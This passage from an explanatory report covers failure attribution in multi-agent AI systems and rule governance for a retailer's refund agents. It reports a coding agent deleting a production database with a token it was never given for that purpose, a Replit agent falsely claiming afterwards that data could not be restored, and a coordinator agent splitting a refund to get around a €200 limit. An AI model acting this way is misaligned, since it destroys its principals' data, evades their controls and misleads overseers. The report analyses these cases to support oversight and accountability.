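| Zhang, Yin and colleagues | Outputs | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant | Outputs | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant | Full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | Full records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The TraceElephant figures assume that the model is given the correct answer to the original task. Without it, accuracy with full records falls to 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step. Both studies used older models, so current ones may do better. Still, the comparison within TraceElephant is good evidence for storing inputs, which nearly doubled accuracy on the step.

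Methods from later in 2026 address particular weaknesses. *DCFA* (2026) builds a graph of which steps depend on which, because models that only read a log do worse as the log gets longer. *CoLFA* (2026) aims to reduce both the cost of the analysis and its errors. *ASCon* (2026) looks for several faulty agents and steps instead of assuming there is only one, and identifies a type of failure for each.

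The best-known list of failure types is MAST, a 2025 taxonomy with 14 entries, such as repeating a step or losing the conversation history. Developers can use its categories to count recurring faults, but not to locate the fault in a particular run. MAST is based on systems whose agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds failures that arise only when agents work for different people and hold private information, as the retailer's agents and the courier's claims agent would.

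A model's verdict on one refund is only a lead for the retailer to check. Verdicts on many failures are more useful. On the one system for which Zhang, Yin and colleagues had enough logs, all three of their methods correctly identified the agent that failed most often, even though they were often wrong about individual runs.

### Why the step is harder to find, and who is to blame

Part of the difference arises because the refund system has four agents but about ten tool calls per request, so a guess at the agent is more likely to be right than a guess at the call. Errors also tend to surface long after they occur. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the owner of an online course platform describes letting a coding agent run a command to remove some newly created servers. The owner hadn't noticed that the agent had earlier swapped in an older version of the file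 that listed what the command controlled. As a result, the command deleted the whole production system. An investigator who looked only at the deletion would have missed the file swap that made the command dangerous.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also acknowledges that several steps can pass the test for a decisive error. Suppose the records agent misreads a €20 order as €200, a payments agent proposes paying €200, and a guard model meant to compare the amount with the order approves it. Correcting either the records agent or the guard model would have prevented the loss.

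The two collections would label this run differently. Zhang, Yin and colleagues choose the earliest such mistake, so they would name the records agent. Chen and colleagues choose the point when the failure became inevitable. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, they attribute the failure to that agent, which here is the guard model. Part of the disagreement between methods therefore comes from different definitions of "responsible", which better models won't change.

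The payments agent is also a cause, since no money would have moved without it, but it followed its instructions. Blame depends on duties as well as causes, and some of those duties belong to people. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points to aviation, where investigators nearly always examine the maintenance and training decisions behind a technical failure. In the coffee machine case, the retailer had left open the loophole that the coordinator found.

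### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when a login failed. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses. One request removed the database and, it seemed, its backups. According to Crane, this took nine seconds.

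The records documented the deletion well. Both companies published the same command, with the volume's identifier, and Railway confirmed that the token was valid and had access to the whole account. These details are enough to identify which check should have stopped the deletion. According to Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, users could undo deletions made through Railway's website for 48 hours, but deletions made through its programming interface took effect immediately.

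The records could not show why the agent chose to delete anything. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and it listed the rules it had broken. It wrote this answer, which Crane presents as a confession, after the deletion and in response to an accusing question. A model can produce a plausible explanation without any access to what caused its earlier output. Leung and colleagues report that the agent in the Replit deletion wrongly claimed afterwards that nobody could restore the data. For a reconstruction that would satisfy an insurer, they would want the original prompts, the tool calls, the log of access to the token and the state of the backups.

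The two companies also disagreed about Railway's tokens. Crane wrote that every token had full powers, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but the process for creating a token didn't make the choice clear. The deletion had only made the recent backups look unavailable, but Crane believed they were gone. He restored a copy three months old, then spent a day helping customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full. An investigator relying on the first account would have overestimated the loss.

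There had been a warning eleven days earlier, when a customer deleted the wrong volume through the same interface and lost production data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that the interface deleted volumes permanently, as its documentation stated. The thread later closed automatically as "solved".

After the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the interface could also be undone for 48 hours. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how customers create tokens. These changes limit the damage, but an agent that finds a powerful token can still start a deletion, and the data will be lost if nobody notices within two days. Leung and colleagues gave the case their lowest score for control because only instructions kept the agent away from production. Raising that score would require putting the token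 and the delete function out of the agent's reach, or having someone else approve deletions.

### What 120 vetoes reveal about one rule

Most evidence about limits comes from ordinary vetoes. Suppose version 15 of the refund policy adds a fraud rule that blocks a refund if the customer has received another in the past 30 days. In its first month the rule produces 120 vetoes, and reviewers overturn 100 of them.

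An 83% overturn rate looks like a reason to delete the rule. But the 20 upheld vetoes saved €1,600 if the average refund was €80. Reviewing all 120 cost about €180, at three minutes each and €30 an hour. If each honest customer's wait costs the retailer d euros in goodwill, deleting the rule pays only if

180 + 100d > 1,600,

which means that d must exceed €14.20. The retailer should first look for a narrower rule:

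| Customer's refunds in the past 30 days | Vetoes | Overturned | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 | 86 | 4 |
| Two or more | 30 | 14 | 16 |

If the rule applied only after two earlier refunds, the retailer would avoid 90 reviews and 86 needless waits but pay out about €320 more in unjustified refunds. That is worthwhile if a wait costs more than about €2.15. But the estimate is based on only four upheld vetoes, and with so few, the true monthly average could be around ten. The retailer chose the threshold after looking at these data, so it should check whether the pattern holds in another month.

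An overturned veto may have been correct. If reviewers catch 80% of the refunds they should refuse, and they refused 20, they probably should have refused 25 and approved 5 by mistake. A second employee should therefore review a sample of cases without knowing the first decision. A model may be a poor substitute for that employee. The model Im used to judge customer-service conversations repeated its verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring in only 56.2% of cases.

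The cause may also lie outside the rule. If the software counted failed payments as earlier refunds, the retailer should correct the count and keep the threshold.

### Replaying a month of actions

Before adopting version 16, the retailer can run it on the month's 300,000 recorded actions. Once version 15 has reproduced the original verdicts, the software applies version 16 and lists every verdict that differs. Each pass would take about 13 seconds at the 24,000 decisions a second that FORGE reached in its replay test.

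| Verdict under version 16 | Actions |
|---|---|
| Same as before | 299,903 |
| Allowed instead of vetoed | 90 |
| Vetoed instead of allowed | 7 |

The retailer expected the 90 but not the 7, because a looser rule shouldn't block anything new. The 7 came from a bug that merges customers who share an address, and the retailer would have missed it by checking only the 120 vetoes. If the records lack a fact that the new rule needs, the software should report "undecidable", the third verdict that Nian and colleagues allow for, and not treat the action as permitted.

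However, the log shows only what the agents did under the old rule. A replay is reliable only up to the first changed verdict in each request, because the agents might have acted differently after it. Suppose the retailer had tested its €200 limit by replay before introducing it. The replay would have shown the €360 coffee machine refund as €360 saved. With the limit actually in force, the coordinator responded to the veto by splitting the refund, so the limit saved nothing.

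Loosening a rule creates the opposite error. The replay counts 4 extra unjustified refunds, but it can't include claims that customers never made because they expected a refusal. Changed verdicts also affect later ones. Each of those 4 refunds would have counted as an earlier refund the next time the customer complained, so the software has to update its refund totals during the replay.

The retailer can narrow the uncertainty by rerunning the affected requests with live agents on the test copy. The rerun uses simulated customers, so it won't show how real ones would respond. The next stage is therefore a trial that applies version 16 to a random half of customers. Staff would have to review the newly allowed refunds after payment to find out which were unjustified. The retailer would expect about 2 unjustified refunds a month in that half. If staff found 8 in a month, chance would be a very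 unlikely explanation, and the retailer should end the trial.

### Approving changes and preventing drift

A rule change can affect more money than any single refund, so it needs a decision record of its own:

```json
{"policy": "refunds v16", "replaces": "refunds v15",
 "change": "fraud rule applies after two refunds in 30 days, not one",
 "reason": "reviewers overturned 100 of 120 vetoes",
 "replay": {"actions": 300000, "newly_allowed": 90, "newly_vetoed": 0},
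 "proposed_by": "manager H. Lind", "approved_by": "finance director A. Novak",
 "starts": "2027-01-11", "expires": "2027-04-11"}
```

The person who approves the change should not be the one who proposed it, and no agent should be able to edit the policy. The retailer should keep every old version so that it can interpret old records and quickly restore an earlier one. If a repair to a refund rule fails, the current version should stay in force. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) tested repairs to faulty updates of a personal agent. None of the 20 repairs based on templates passed verification, and two by GPT-5.6 Luna fixed the known faults but made the agent less useful.

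Even careful approvals can add up to a policy that is too loose. Wrongful vetoes annoy customers and create work for staff, but nobody complains about a harm that a rule prevented, so there is plenty of evidence for each proposal to loosen a rule. Ten changes that each cost the retailer €320 a month would together cost it €3,200 a month, although no single change looked expensive.

The retailer can make prevented harm more visible by reporting the value of upheld vetoes alongside the number of overturned ones. A correct veto is a near miss, and Ezell and colleagues note that aviation and healthcare collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. A rule that never fires is harder to judge, because it may be useless or may be deterring the claims it forbids. Planted test refunds can at least show whether the rule still works.

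Past failures should also become permanent tests. Every new version would have to block the second €180 refund for the coffee machine, even if many customers had since complained about the limit. The expiry date in the record helps too, because the stricter rule returns unless someone argues again for the looser one. Finally, the retailer should replay each proposal against both the current version and a fixed older one, so that the approver sees the combined effect of all the changes since the older version and not only the latest €320.
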